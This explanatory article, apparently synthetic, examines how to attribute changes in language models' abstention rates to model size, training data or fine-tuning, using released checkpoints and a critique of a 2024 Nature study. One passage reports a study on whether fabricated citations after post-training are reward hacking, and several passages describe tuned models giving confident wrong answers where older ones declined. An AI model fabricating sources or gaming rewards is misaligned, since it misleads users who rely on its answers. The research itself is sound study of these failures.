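# Attributing behavioural changes to scale or to fine-tuning from released model checkpoints

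## Released models and what differs between them

A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A chatbot is a language model that has been trained further in how to answer people. Companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba release new versions every few months, and each version behaves a little differently from the last, often in ways that its developer did not announce. Attribution here means working out which part of the training caused a given change. This is hard because outsiders see the finished models but seldom the training.

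Suppose that a small model from two years ago answers 300 of 1,000 hard factual questions with some form of "I don't know", which researchers call an abstention. (Developers often call it a refusal, a word they also use for turning down harmful requests.) Its successor abstains on 50. The successor is ten times larger, and its developer trained it on far more text and tuned it for longer on people's preferences between answers. Size could explain the drop, because a larger model stores more facts. The new text may also cover these questions better, or preference tuning may have rewarded answers that sound confident. The cause matters if the model now guesses where it used to abstain. A developer can change the tuning data fairly easily, but if size is the cause, the next, larger model will probably guess even more.

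Meta changed several things at once between Llama 2 and Llama 3, which makes their effects hard to separate. According to the company's own paper on the family, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it increased the training text from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion, used almost 50 times as much computation on the largest model, and tightened the quality checks on its data at every stage.

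### From raw text to chatbot

Training begins with *pretraining*. The developer sets a neural network's parameters (its weights, the numbers that determine its output) to random values, feeds it text, and after each batch adjusts the parameters to give the token that came next a higher probability. Training minimises the average of −log p(next token). Meta's Llama Team pretrained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens.

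Many developers now add an intermediate stage called *mid-training*. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the same next-token task on a smaller, better corpus, chosen to build skills such as reasoning, coding and following instructions. Developers use different names for it. The Llama Team first lengthened the text that the model can take in at once, using about 800 billion tokens, and then "annealed" the model by lowering the learning rate to zero while raising the share of its best data. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a "reasoning stage" of about 5 trillion tokens. The result of this stage is the base model, which does not consistently answer questions. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

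Everything after that is post-training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer collects prompts with good responses and continues next-token training on the responses alone. *Preference tuning* uses comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those picks, then trains the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The Llama Team ran six rounds of fine-tuning followed by DPO, with new comparisons and new fine-tuning data in each. Many developers also use *reinforcement learning* on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. The Qwen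 Team used 3,995 such problems for its flagship model.

A developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point in this process. Long training runs produce many checkpoints, but developers release few of them. For Llama 3.1, Meta released two at each of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the base model and the "Instruct" model from the end of post-training. Outsiders usually do not get access to both versions of a closed model, which a company offers only as a service. When the Llama Team wanted to compare its 405-billion-parameter base model with rivals of similar strength, it could not get a full set of scores for any of them, either because the developer had not released the base model or because the service did not reveal token probabilities. If a closed model's abstention rate falls from one version to the next, an outsider cannot examine the model as it was before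 tuning.

### Counterfactuals and confounders

To say that tuning caused the fall from 300 abstentions to 50 is to compare the successor with a counterfactual model, one that does not exist but would have the same size and training text with the old tuning. The causal effect of tuning is the difference between the two models' abstention rates.

The hypothetical successor differs from its predecessor in training data, size and tuning, so separating the three effects would require at least two intermediate models, also hypothetical. One is the old model retrained on the new text, and the other is that retrained model at ten times the size. Comparing each model with the next would give the effects of data, size and tuning in turn, and these would add up to the whole change. The effect attributed to each might still depend on the order in which the changes are made. For example, tuning may lower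 abstention a great deal in a large model and hardly at all in a small one, in which case size and tuning interact.

Since nobody has trained the imaginary models, outsiders use real ones instead, which introduces confounders, factors that affect both which treatment a model received and how it behaves. Release date is one example. A team working in 2026 has more computing power than it had in 2024, so it trains larger models, but it also has better text and a different tuning recipe. A chart of abstention against size across those years would therefore show a trend even if size had no effect.

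*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model itself as a confounder of this kind. It analyses the scores of 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, most of them fine-tuned by third parties, and finds that models with different bases show different patterns across benchmarks. The leaderboard has a column for the base model, but the entry is often itself a fine-tuned model, and Jin and colleagues could identify the original base model for only 3,360. Retraining models from scratch with one thing changed at a time would address the problem directly, but they call the cost prohibitive.

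Some things that vary with a model's size are caused by it, so they are not confounders in the strict sense. If a developer trains its small models by a different method because they are small, comparing the two sizes measures the combined effect of parameter count and method. That may be what a customer choosing between two products needs, but it is the wrong measure of whether more parameters alone would reduce abstention. Developers' reports show how much besides parameter count can differ between sizes.

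### What changes along with size

The clearest case is Google DeepMind's Gemma 2, which comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team trained the 27B model from scratch on next tokens and the two smaller ones by *knowledge distillation*. In distillation a small model, the student, learns to match the whole probability distribution of a larger one, the teacher, where ordinary training would give it only the single token that came next. Write T(x | c) for the probability that the teacher gives to token x after the context c, and S(x | c) for the student's. Training then minimises

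−Σₓ T(x | c) · log S(x | c)

over the contexts in the training text. The amount of text differs too: 2 trillion tokens for the smallest model, 8 trillion for the middle one and 13 trillion for the largest. Anyone who compares the 9B with the 27B model therefore changes the parameters, the quantity of text and the training objective all at once.

The Gemma Team trained a 2B model twice on 500 billion tokens, once from scratch and once by distillation from a 7B teacher. The distilled model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for the model trained from scratch. The released 9B and 27B base models differ by 4.5 points on the average of a wider set of benchmarks. These two differences come from different tests and model sizes, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, but a distillation effect that large could hide much of the effect of model size.

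Distillation also shifts what a model gets right, which is a bigger concern for abstention than the average score. He et al. tested this using teachers from OLMo 2, a model family developed openly by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and students with one billion parameters. They trained students on the same data mixture from two starting points: random weights, for 100 billion tokens, and a checkpoint that had already seen 4 trillion tokens, for 60 billion more. Moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall in the students trained from random weights. In those trained from the checkpoint, distillation still improved reasoning, but at no strength did it beat plain next-token training on recall.

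He and colleagues explain this by the teacher's confidence. The teacher puts most of its probability on a few tokens for mathematics and instructions, but spreads it thinly for rare facts. By the end of pretraining, a student had learned 67% of the facts on which the teacher was most confident and 5% of those on which it was least confident. The facts left to learn in mid-training were mostly those the teacher taught badly, and for the hardest facts the training signal towards the right answer fell to about half of what it is under ordinary training. They did not measure abstention, but a model that abstains sensibly does so on facts it lacks, and two models of equal size may lack different facts because one of them had a teacher.

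In the same experiments, the gap in recall between distilled and plainly trained students narrowed after identical post-training, and with larger teachers it sometimes reversed. This was partly because the plainly trained students lost more facts during post-training. In comparisons of base and tuned models, how much tuning appears to damage a model's knowledge can therefore depend on how the developer pretrained it.

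Gemma 3 removes one of these differences, since all four sizes were trained by distillation, but others remain. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 1B model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 4B on 4 trillion, the 12B on 12 trillion and the 27B on 14 trillion. The 1B model also lacks the image encoder that the others have, and its context window is a quarter as long. In the Qwen2 family, the smallest model got the most data. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that they relaxed their quality filter to obtain 12 trillion tokens, found no significant gain over the stricter set of 7 trillion, and used the larger set only for the 0.5B model. The 1.5B, 7B and 72B models were each trained on about 7 trillion. From the smallest model to the largest, tokens per parameter fall from roughly 2,000 to 500 in Gemma 3 and from 24,000 to 100 in Qwen2. Comparing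 sizes within either family therefore mixes the effect of parameter count with that of training length, in proportions that differ between the two families.

In some families, the meaning of size is unclear. A mixture-of-experts model holds many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, so it has separate counts of total and active parameters. The Qwen2 mixture-of-experts model has 57 billion total parameters and 14 billion active ones. Yang and colleagues built it from copies of the 7B model's weights, then trained it on another 4.5 trillion tokens. Developers can also shrink a large model by pruning parts of it and retraining the rest. In Gemma 4, nearly every size has its own design. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists two small models with extra embedding tables, which bring 2.3 billion "effective" parameters up to 5 billion in total, and 4.5 billion up to 8 billion. The 12B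 model takes in images and sound without the separate encoders that the other models use, the 26B is a mixture of experts with 3.8 billion active parameters, and the 31B is an ordinary dense network. The report's pretraining section gives no token counts.

Researchers who compare sizes within a family usually assume that most of these differences are absent. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) arranges open models, including Gemma 3 and several generations of Qwen, in a grid of family by size to estimate the effect of scale while "holding architecture, tokenizer, and pretraining mixture fixed". That assumption is sound for the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, but only approximate for the architecture and pretraining mixture, and it leaves out the number of training tokens. This may matter little for the paper's question, which is how mathematical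 skill carries over from one language to another. It would bear directly on the main result of a study of how size affects abstention.

Developers also tune models differently depending on their size. The Qwen Team used its two largest Qwen3 models, the dense 32B and the 235B mixture of experts, as teachers for the other six. Both teachers went through four stages of post-training: fine-tuning on long written reasoning, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, fine-tuning that combined reasoning with quick answers, and general reinforcement learning with rewards for more than 20 kinds of task. The six smaller models instead learned from the teachers' responses, then generated their own while training moved their token probabilities towards the teacher's. "Tuned" therefore refers to a different process for the 32B model than for the 14B model. Meta introduced a smaller difference in Llama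 3 by using the flagship 405B model to improve the smaller models in post-training. On code, the 8B and 70B models improved markedly when trained on data from a larger model, while the 405B model did not improve when trained on its own output and sometimes got worse.

A student model that copies its teacher's refusals would learn to decline questions the teacher could not answer, rather than those it cannot answer itself. If the teacher rarely declines, its students probably will too. The whole family would then show similar abstention rates at every size because of a single decision about its largest model, and an outsider could easily take this as proof that size does not matter.

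### What "base" and "tuned" contain

The labels "base" and "tuned" cause trouble even when comparing a base model with its own tuned version. That comparison seems to avoid the other problems because both models have the same number of parameters, the same architecture and the same pretraining.

A "base" model may have been trained on more than ordinary text. Yang and colleagues call the Qwen2 base models "unaligned to human preferences", but they also mixed high-quality instruction data for many tasks into the pretraining, as in earlier Qwen models, to improve instruction following. The Qwen Team went much further with Qwen3, using Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of text, including textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code, and to clean up text extracted from PDF files. Qwen3 base models were therefore trained on a large amount of text generated by a tuned predecessor,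 including many answers, and nobody outside Alibaba can tell how often those answers were "I don't know".

More than one developer follows this practice. According to He and colleagues, OLMo 2's mid-training mixture contains FLAN, a well-known collection of instruction data. The Llama Team used Llama 2's chat model to classify web pages by whether they met the team's standards, then trained a filter on the results, so a tuned model helped select the next base model's training data. Distillation can also expose a model to the effects of post-training early. He and colleagues used Instruct models as teachers in their experiments, and they note that researchers and leading developers increasingly use post-trained models as teachers. A student trained to match such a teacher token by token during mid-training picks up some effects of the teacher's post-training before its own post-training begins.

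"Base" is therefore a matter of degree. When a base model has already learned much of what tuning teaches, comparing it with the tuned model understates the effect of tuning-style data over the whole of training, by an amount that varies between model families. If tuning seems to change abstention less in Qwen3 than in Llama 3, the reason may be that more of the change had already happened in Qwen3's base model.

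"Tuned" covers many operations, some of which target abstention directly. The Llama Team wanted Llama 3 to answer what it knows and decline the rest, so they built training data from passages in the pretraining text. Llama 3 generates a factual question about a passage, answers it several times, then judges the answers for accuracy against the passage and for informativeness. Where the answers are consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 generates a refusal to use as training data. The Gemma reports of 2024, 2025 and 2026 state in nearly identical sentences that adding examples of hedging and refusal improves scores for factual accuracy without lowering other scores, but none of these passages gives a quantity.

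Tuning may therefore both raise abstention, through data of this sort, and lower it, through comparisons in which people prefer a confident answer. Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows only the net effect, and cannot show that preference tuning, rather than some other ingredient, was responsible.

Recent work on other behaviours has the same limitation. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) covers twelve open checkpoints from three lineages, spanning base, fine-tuned, preference-tuned and reinforcement-tuned stages. On 900 questions that called for sources, the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it, and the models almost never abstained. The rise is too large to be noise, but Naboulsi leaves its cause open. Training may have rewarded answers that look well sourced, or the models may have become better at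 following instructions, including instructions to cite. Separating these explanations would require changing the reward during training.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, compared seven public models derived from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a measure of how far a tuned model's later layers depend on the changes in its earlier ones. The scores ranged from −0.54 to +2.20. The common base rules out architecture as the reason for the spread, but Zhou notes that released models "still confound data, objective, update size, and training history". One of the seven is a Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own R1. Models from different companies and families may therefore behave alike because they were trained on outputs from the same model, and an analyst who counts them as independent cases overestimates the evidence.

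### Families built for study

A few groups publish models precisely so that others can examine the training, though each group opens a different part of it.

In 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia, a set of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every size in the main set was trained on the same public text in the same order, and no public family comes closer to varying size alone. EleutherAI also published 154 checkpoints for each size, which let researchers follow a behaviour through a single training run. But the models are weak by current standards, and Pythia has no official tuned versions, so researchers studying preference tuning have to do the tuning themselves.

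OLMo 2, which Ai2 released in 2024 and 2025, covers more of the sequence. He and colleagues chose it because it has intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and several sizes, which let them take the 1B model after 4 trillion tokens and train it differently from there. Its successor, OLMo 3, adds the Think series, models trained to reason at length before answering, and Ai2 again published data and checkpoints from the successive stages. Enevoldsen and colleagues report that the pretraining text of both generations is about 90% English, and they name two more families whose text outsiders can inspect, Apertus at 40% and EuroLLM at 50%. OLMo 2's mid-training data includes FLAN, so the distinction between base and tuned models is still unclear, but researchers can count the examples of abstention in that data, which is impossible with Qwen3.

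Ai2 also released Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, along with its tuning data, its code and the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. An outsider can therefore see at which stage a behaviour appears. The stages are cumulative, as Zhou points out, so comparing the checkpoints before and after DPO shows what DPO did to a model that had already had this particular fine-tuning. DPO might have a different effect on another starting model. Meta has not published the base models' pretraining text, however.

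Most studies of abstention have to use ordinary commercial model families, because these include the strongest and most widely used open models. The table below shows what each comparison holds constant, assuming that the developer made the tuned model from the published base model.

| Factor | Base and tuned version of one size | Sizes within one family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Same | Differ; total and active counts may diverge | Can match roughly |
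| Architecture | Same | Usually similar, but not in Gemma 4 | Differs |
| Tokenizer | Same, with added markers for chat | Same | Usually differs |
| Pretraining text | Same | Similar, with exceptions such as Qwen2 0.5B | Differs, and is mostly secret |
| Number of tokens | Same | Often differs, in either direction | Differs |
| Plain training or distillation | Same | May differ, as in Gemma 2 | May differ |
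| Instruction data before tuning | Same, but the amount is usually unknown | Probably similar | Differs |
| Tuning data and method | Differ, all ingredients at once | May differ, as in Qwen3 | Differ |
| Learning from other models' outputs | May enter before tuning, during it or both | Small models often learn from large ones | Families may share a teacher |

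## The 2024 Nature study of avoided questions and wrong answers

Much of the concern about models that guess at questions older ones avoided goes back to a 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The larger and more heavily tuned ones left fewer questions unanswered and gave more wrong answers. All of these models are now old. The most recent GPT-4 version in the study dates from June 2023, and none of the models was built to reason at length before answering. The study is still worth close attention because it tried to separate the effect of scale from that of tuning using only finished models, and because Zhou and colleagues published every prompt, response and grade.

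### Thirty-two models and five sets of tasks

OpenAI made ten of the models: four GPT-3 base models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and six tuned successors, the last two of which are versions of GPT-4. Meta made another ten: four original LLaMA base models, three Llama 2 base models, and the three Llama 2 Chat models tuned from the Llama 2 base models. BigScience, an open research collaboration, made the other twelve: six BLOOM base models, with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and a tuned version of each, called BLOOMZ. Zhou and colleagues call base models "raw" and tuned models "shaped-up".

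The questions fall into five sets. "Addition" has 3,142 sums with numbers of up to 100 digits, and "anagram" has 1,570 scrambled words of 3 to 20 letters. "Locality" has 2,341 questions such as which city is the largest within 98 km of Altea. "Science" combines 1,000 multiple-choice questions in basic science with more than 500 at graduate level. "Transforms" has 730 editing and formatting jobs, such as moving the times in a conference schedule. Some of these tasks, such as adding two 100-digit numbers, test skill more than knowledge of facts, so training a model to admit ignorance of facts may not carry over to them.

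Zhou and colleagues put each question in 15 wordings taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams and the internet. They gave no system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) and set the models to always pick the most probable token. This produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to grade by hand, so they wrote pattern-matching rules to sort each one as correct, avoidant or incorrect.

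"Avoidant" is a broader category than abstention. It includes "I don't know" answers, refusals on ethical grounds, and non-conforming output such as rambling, even though rambling is not the same as declining to answer.

### The share of wrong answers among those not correct

A fall in the avoidant share does not by itself mean that a model has become more reckless. A model that can answer more questions has fewer left to avoid. Zhou and colleagues therefore also calculated

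i / (a + i)

where i is the number of incorrect responses and a the number of avoidant ones. The correct responses drop out, leaving the proportion of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer. They call a high value "ultracrepidarian", after an old word for people who give opinions on matters they know nothing about.

Suppose that four models answer the same 1,000 questions:

| Model | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | i / (a + i) |
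|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 500 | 300 | 37.5% |
| B | 600 | 250 | 150 | 37.5% |
| C | 600 | 100 | 300 | 75% |
| D | 500 | 200 | 300 | 60% |

Model B avoids half as many questions as model A, but only because it answers more questions correctly. Of the questions each model fails to answer correctly, B avoids the same share as A. Model C is as accurate as B but gives twice as many wrong answers, and the measure reflects this difference.

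The measure can mislead in a case like D. Suppose that D learned the answers to 300 questions that A avoided and treats the other 700 exactly as A does. The measure rises from 37.5% to 60% even though no question has gone from avoided to wrong, because the 300 questions that dropped out of the calculation were all ones A had avoided. Telling D from a model that has begun to guess requires following individual questions from model to model and counting how many went from avoidant to incorrect, which the published responses would allow. In multiple-choice sets, a model that stops avoiding and guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, so some of its gain in accuracy comes from guessing.

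Newer models vary widely on almost the same measure. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to 36 models and calculated i/(p + i + a), where p counts partly correct answers. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but scored 81% and 64% on this measure. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly and scored 26%. Among models with public weights, the larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently score lower on the measure. These percentages are not comparable with those from 2024, because Jackson and colleagues told each model that admitting ignorance was better than being wrong. But they show that models of the same period and accuracy can differ greatly in how often they guess, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

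### The GPT sequence

In the *Nature* study, the share of questions that OpenAI's models avoided fell sharply between ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, and text-davinci-003, and wrong answers increasingly took the place of avoidance. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4. The Llama models showed the same trend, but less strongly. Zhou and colleagues also surveyed people on how hard the questions looked. Correlations between perceived difficulty and avoidance were few and weak, so models mostly did not avoid harder questions more often. Users could not be relied on to catch the errors either. In a second survey, participants misjudged whether responses were right in 10% to 40% of cases, according to Futurism.

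Zhou and colleagues report that their base models tended to produce text that nobody could read as an answer. Among tuned models, they saw some movement from such text towards real admissions of ignorance, which they call positive but found inconsistent and too small to offset the overall fall in avoidance. Press reports instead presented that fall as a loss of modesty. In *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer*, Desmarais (2024) wrote that the earlier models would say they could not find an answer or needed more information.

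The GPT sequence cannot show what caused the fall, because many things change at once after the four base models. OpenAI trained those four on 300 billion tokens each, so differences among them may well reflect parameter count. It then tuned text-davinci-001 and 002 on human-written demonstrations and on the best samples from its own models, and used RLHF for text-davinci-003. It classed text-davinci-001 as GPT-3 and the other two as GPT-3.5, so the base model probably changed too. For the last three models, it added an output filter that is separate from the weights. Zhou and colleagues could not list token counts or compute figures for any of the six tuned models, or a size for GPT-4.

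The step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 looks most promising for isolating the effect of preference tuning, because it adds RLHF while the listed size stays at 175 billion parameters. But OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time, and outsiders cannot tell what else changed.

### Nine pairs of base and tuned models

To separate the effects of scale and tuning, Zhou and colleagues compared base and tuned models in the families with public weights. BLOOM provides six pairs of a base model and its tuned version, and Llama 2 provides three. The two models in each pair have the same size and pretraining. The tuned models avoided questions far less often than the base models and gave far more wrong answers.

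This is the study's best causal evidence, and it supports the conclusion that tuning as a whole replaced avoidant responses with wrong answers in these two families. However, Zhou and colleagues did not run all the models the same way. They used an outside company's service for the Llama 2 base models and their own machines for the Chat versions. They also compressed BLOOMZ's weights to four bits to fit it on one machine, though only the largest size can have needed this. Neither difference seems likely to produce an effect this large, though compression might reduce the 176B model's accuracy somewhat.

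The bundles have little in common. Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, made BLOOMZ by supervised fine-tuning on existing datasets in 46 languages, covering tasks such as question answering, translation and summarising. In training, short responses carry the same weight as long ones, and most are a single sentence. The tuned models became biased towards short outputs, and BLOOMZ wrote 70% fewer characters than BLOOM on programming problems. Such training teaches a model to produce text in the form of an answer and then stop, which alone could turn many rambling continuations into answers, right or wrong.

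Meta's procedure was much longer. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes supervised fine-tuning on 27,540 examples, followed by RLHF with more than a million human comparisons and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions. The earlier ones relied on *rejection sampling*, in which the model generates several answers to a prompt and is then trained on the one the reward model scores highest. At the end, Meta added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

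BLOOMZ had no preference tuning. Since Zhou and colleagues report that their observations on GPT and LLaMA also hold for BLOOM, people's taste for confident answers cannot be the only cause of the change. Supervised training on tasks with set answers seems to be enough to produce it. The Llama pairs cannot show whether preference tuning adds to the effect, because the Chat models add supervised tuning and RLHF together. Subtracting the change in the BLOOM pairs from the change in the Llama pairs would not isolate the effect of RLHF either, because the two families also differ in pretraining and supervised data.

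The nine pairs also provide less evidence than nine independent experiments would, because in effect they test two tuning recipes. Sutawika and colleagues tuned all six BLOOM models on the same collection. Meta used only its 70B model for rejection sampling and trained the 7B and 13B models on the answers that model produced, so the smaller Chat models partly copy the largest.

Even within one recipe the dose varied. Sutawika and colleagues fine-tuned for 13 billion tokens and chose the final checkpoint of each model by its performance on validation tasks. The token counts that Zhou and colleagues list for BLOOM and BLOOMZ imply that the released versions had very different amounts of tuning:

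| Size of BLOOMZ | Tokens of tuning (billions) |
|---|---|
| 560M | 3.7 |
| 1.1B | 0.5 |
| 1.7B | 8.4 |
| 3B | 8.4 |
| 7.1B | 4.2 |
| 176B | 2.0 |

If the 1.7B pair showed a larger drop in avoidance than the 1.1B pair, the reason could be more parameters or sixteen times as much tuning.

### Plotting outcomes against training compute

To study the effect of scale, Zhou and colleagues plotted avoidance, incorrectness and the share of failures that were wrong answers, i/(a + i), against training compute, with separate trends for base and tuned models. They included all 17 base models and 9 tuned models with known compute figures. Among the base models, wrong answers rose considerably with compute, and so did the number of correct answers. The share of failures that were wrong answers also rose greatly, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that models become more ultracrepidarian (prone to answering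 beyond their knowledge) as they grow.

Separating base from tuned models improves on the GPT sequence because, among the base models, a difference in tuning cannot be mistaken for an effect of scale. But each trend still combines different model families. All seven LLaMA base models used more compute than the eight smallest GPT-3 and BLOOM models, so the right side of the plot is largely LLaMA and the left side has none. A difference in Meta's data or design would therefore appear as a slope. The problem is worse for the tuned models. The five with the least compute are all BLOOMZ and three of the four with the most are Llama 2 Chat, so more compute mostly means a different developer and a different kind of tuning.

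Compute also combines parameters and training tokens into one number. Zhou and colleagues justify this by saying that it usually captures both "if models are well dimensioned", meaning that their developers balanced the two sensibly. But the balance varied widely among these models, from fewer than 2 training tokens per parameter in the largest GPT-3 model to more than 850 in the smallest. LLaMA 65B and BLOOM 176B took nearly the same compute to train, about 5.5 × 10²³ and 5.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so compute cannot explain any difference in how often they avoid questions. LLaMA has little more than a third of BLOOM's parameters but was trained on almost four times as many tokens, and only about 30% of BLOOM's training text was in English, the language of all the questions.

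The compute figures are not quite comparable across model families. Those for GPT-3 and most of the LLaMA models match the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, while BLOOM's are about one and a half times that estimate. This moves the points only slightly on an axis that spans a factor of more than a thousand.

Fitting a separate line to each group of models trained on the same number of tokens would come much closer to isolating the effect of parameter count. The same data include three such groups: the four GPT-3 base models, trained on 300 billion tokens, the five smaller BLOOM models, on 350 billion, and the three Llama 2 base models, on 2 trillion. Agreement among the three lines would be stronger evidence than a single line fitted to all the models. It would still not show what the extra wrong answers replaced. A larger base model may have stopped declining questions,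 or it may just have got better at recognising that a question calls for an answer.

The two trends also can't be assumed to be separate effects that add up. Sutawika and colleagues found that the gap in accuracy between BLOOM and BLOOMZ widened considerably with parameter count on tasks held out from tuning. They did not measure avoidance. If the effect of tuning on avoidance also varies with model size, an average over the nine pairs depends on which sizes are included, and five of the six BLOOM pairs have about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

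### Developers' aims and outside comments

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect developers' desire for high benchmark scores and for models that seem willing, "to look diligent by saying something meaningful at the cost of being wrong". They do not claim that scale or tuning must make models less reliable. They note that tuning has usually penalised answers that hedge, and that one developer aimed to make its models "never evasive". They propose tuning for the right level of avoidance instead, and giving models for medicine and other critical fields an explicit option to decline. In remarks to *Nature* quoted by Futurism, team member José Hernández-Orallo suggested setting a threshold so that a chatbot says it does not know when a question is hard.

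This explanation fits the evidence better than a general law about large models would. The pairs show what two recipes did, and a recipe designed for other goals could have the opposite effect. Meta later used one such recipe when it trained Llama 3 to decline questions it consistently got wrong.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of their survey participants were not experts, that they did not know how often real users write prompts like theirs, and that they left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Three of the four academics who commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) also pointed to newer models that were missing. Pablo Haya Coll, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, complained that *Nature* had taken more than a year to publish a paper it received in June 2023. He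 thought the conclusions probably extended to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were built in much the same way, but not necessarily to OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers. When he tried some of the paper's prompts on o1-preview, it did markedly better on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, of the Open University of Catalonia, praised the work but doubted that many people use language models for anagrams, sums or geographical information. Neither the paper's listed limitations nor the four academics' comments address whether the comparisons could separate scale from tuning.

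By then, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues had collected in an online document dozens of examples from newer models: o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" when the solution was "yummy". On tasks from the hardest 1% of each set, the two o1 models often ran for between 50 and 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. These examples are compatible with Haya Coll's trial, since a model can solve more problems and still rarely decline the ones it cannot solve. But Zhou and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate failures and call them anecdotal, so the examples cannot be used to calculate a rate to compare with those of the older models.

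## Measuring abstention alike in base and tuned models

Zhou and colleagues counted a base model's rambling continuations as avoidance in the *Nature* study. Under that definition, tuning that reduces rambling lowers measured avoidance even if the model declines as many questions as before. Suppose a base model and its tuned version each decline 100 of 1,000 questions. The base model answers 550 and follows the other 350 with further questions or unrelated text, while the tuned model answers 890 and produces such output for 10. Avoidance in this broad sense falls from 45% to 11%.

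Leaving non-conforming output out of the total does not fix this. The base model then abstains on 100 of 650 questions (15%) and the tuned one on 100 of 990 (10%), which still looks like a fall. The base model might have answered all 350 excluded questions, or declined them all, had its output conformed, so its abstention rate is between 10% and 45%. Tuning could have raised the rate by up to 1 percentage point or lowered it by up to 35.

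The simplest safeguard is to report answers, abstentions and non-conforming output as three separate counts. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), the judge also records abstentions and attempted answers separately, because one response can contain both. The experiment pushed five models towards abstention by adding a vector to their internal activations. Qwen 3.5 then abstained in 88% of its responses, but it abstained without also attempting an answer in only 28%. Counting responses that do both as abstentions would therefore roughly triple the reported rate.

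Separate counts show how wide the range is, but narrowing it requires a better prompt. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predict people's choices in bargaining and other games. They ended each prompt with the opening of a JSON record (a standard data format) and measured the probability of each permitted decision as the next token. The permitted decisions received about 90% of the probability with this ending, but less than 10% in base models with simpler endings. They excluded any pair in which either model gave the permitted decisions less than 80% on average. This filter keeps the numbers meaningful, but the base models that pass it are probably the ones that already behave most like tuned models.

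### Three reasons for a real fall

Even a fall in genuine abstentions can mean different things. Imagine that a model attaches to each question a probability that its best answer is right, and declines when this confidence is below a threshold. The older model in the running example gets 90% of 500 questions right, 60% of another 200, 30% of another 250 and 10% of the last 50. Its confidence matches these figures and its threshold is 50%, so it declines 300 questions. Its successor declines only 50, for one of three reasons:

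| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right if it had to answer everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 300 | 570 | 130 | 650 |
| Successor that knows more (90% right on the group of 250) | 50 | 795 | 155 | 800 |
| Successor that separates known from unknown less well (60% confident on the group of 250, still 30% right) | 50 | 645 | 305 | 650 |
| Successor that needs less confidence (threshold of 20%) | 50 | 645 | 305 | 650 |

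Making both models answer every question shows whether the successor can answer more of them correctly, and requires one extra run per model. It cannot distinguish the last two rows, which agree in every column. To do that, a researcher can measure the model's confidence in each answer and keep only the 700 most confident answers from each model, as many as the older model gave. If only the threshold fell, 570 of the 700 are right, as before. If the model's confidence has become a worse guide to which answers are right, some of the group of 250 now rank level with better answers, and only about 537 of the 700 are right. Measuring confidence requires either a second question about each answer or access to token probabilities, and a base model may not respond sensibly to a question about its own confidence.

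The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering with confidence c then earns c − λ(1 − c) on average, which is positive when

c > λ / (1 + λ)

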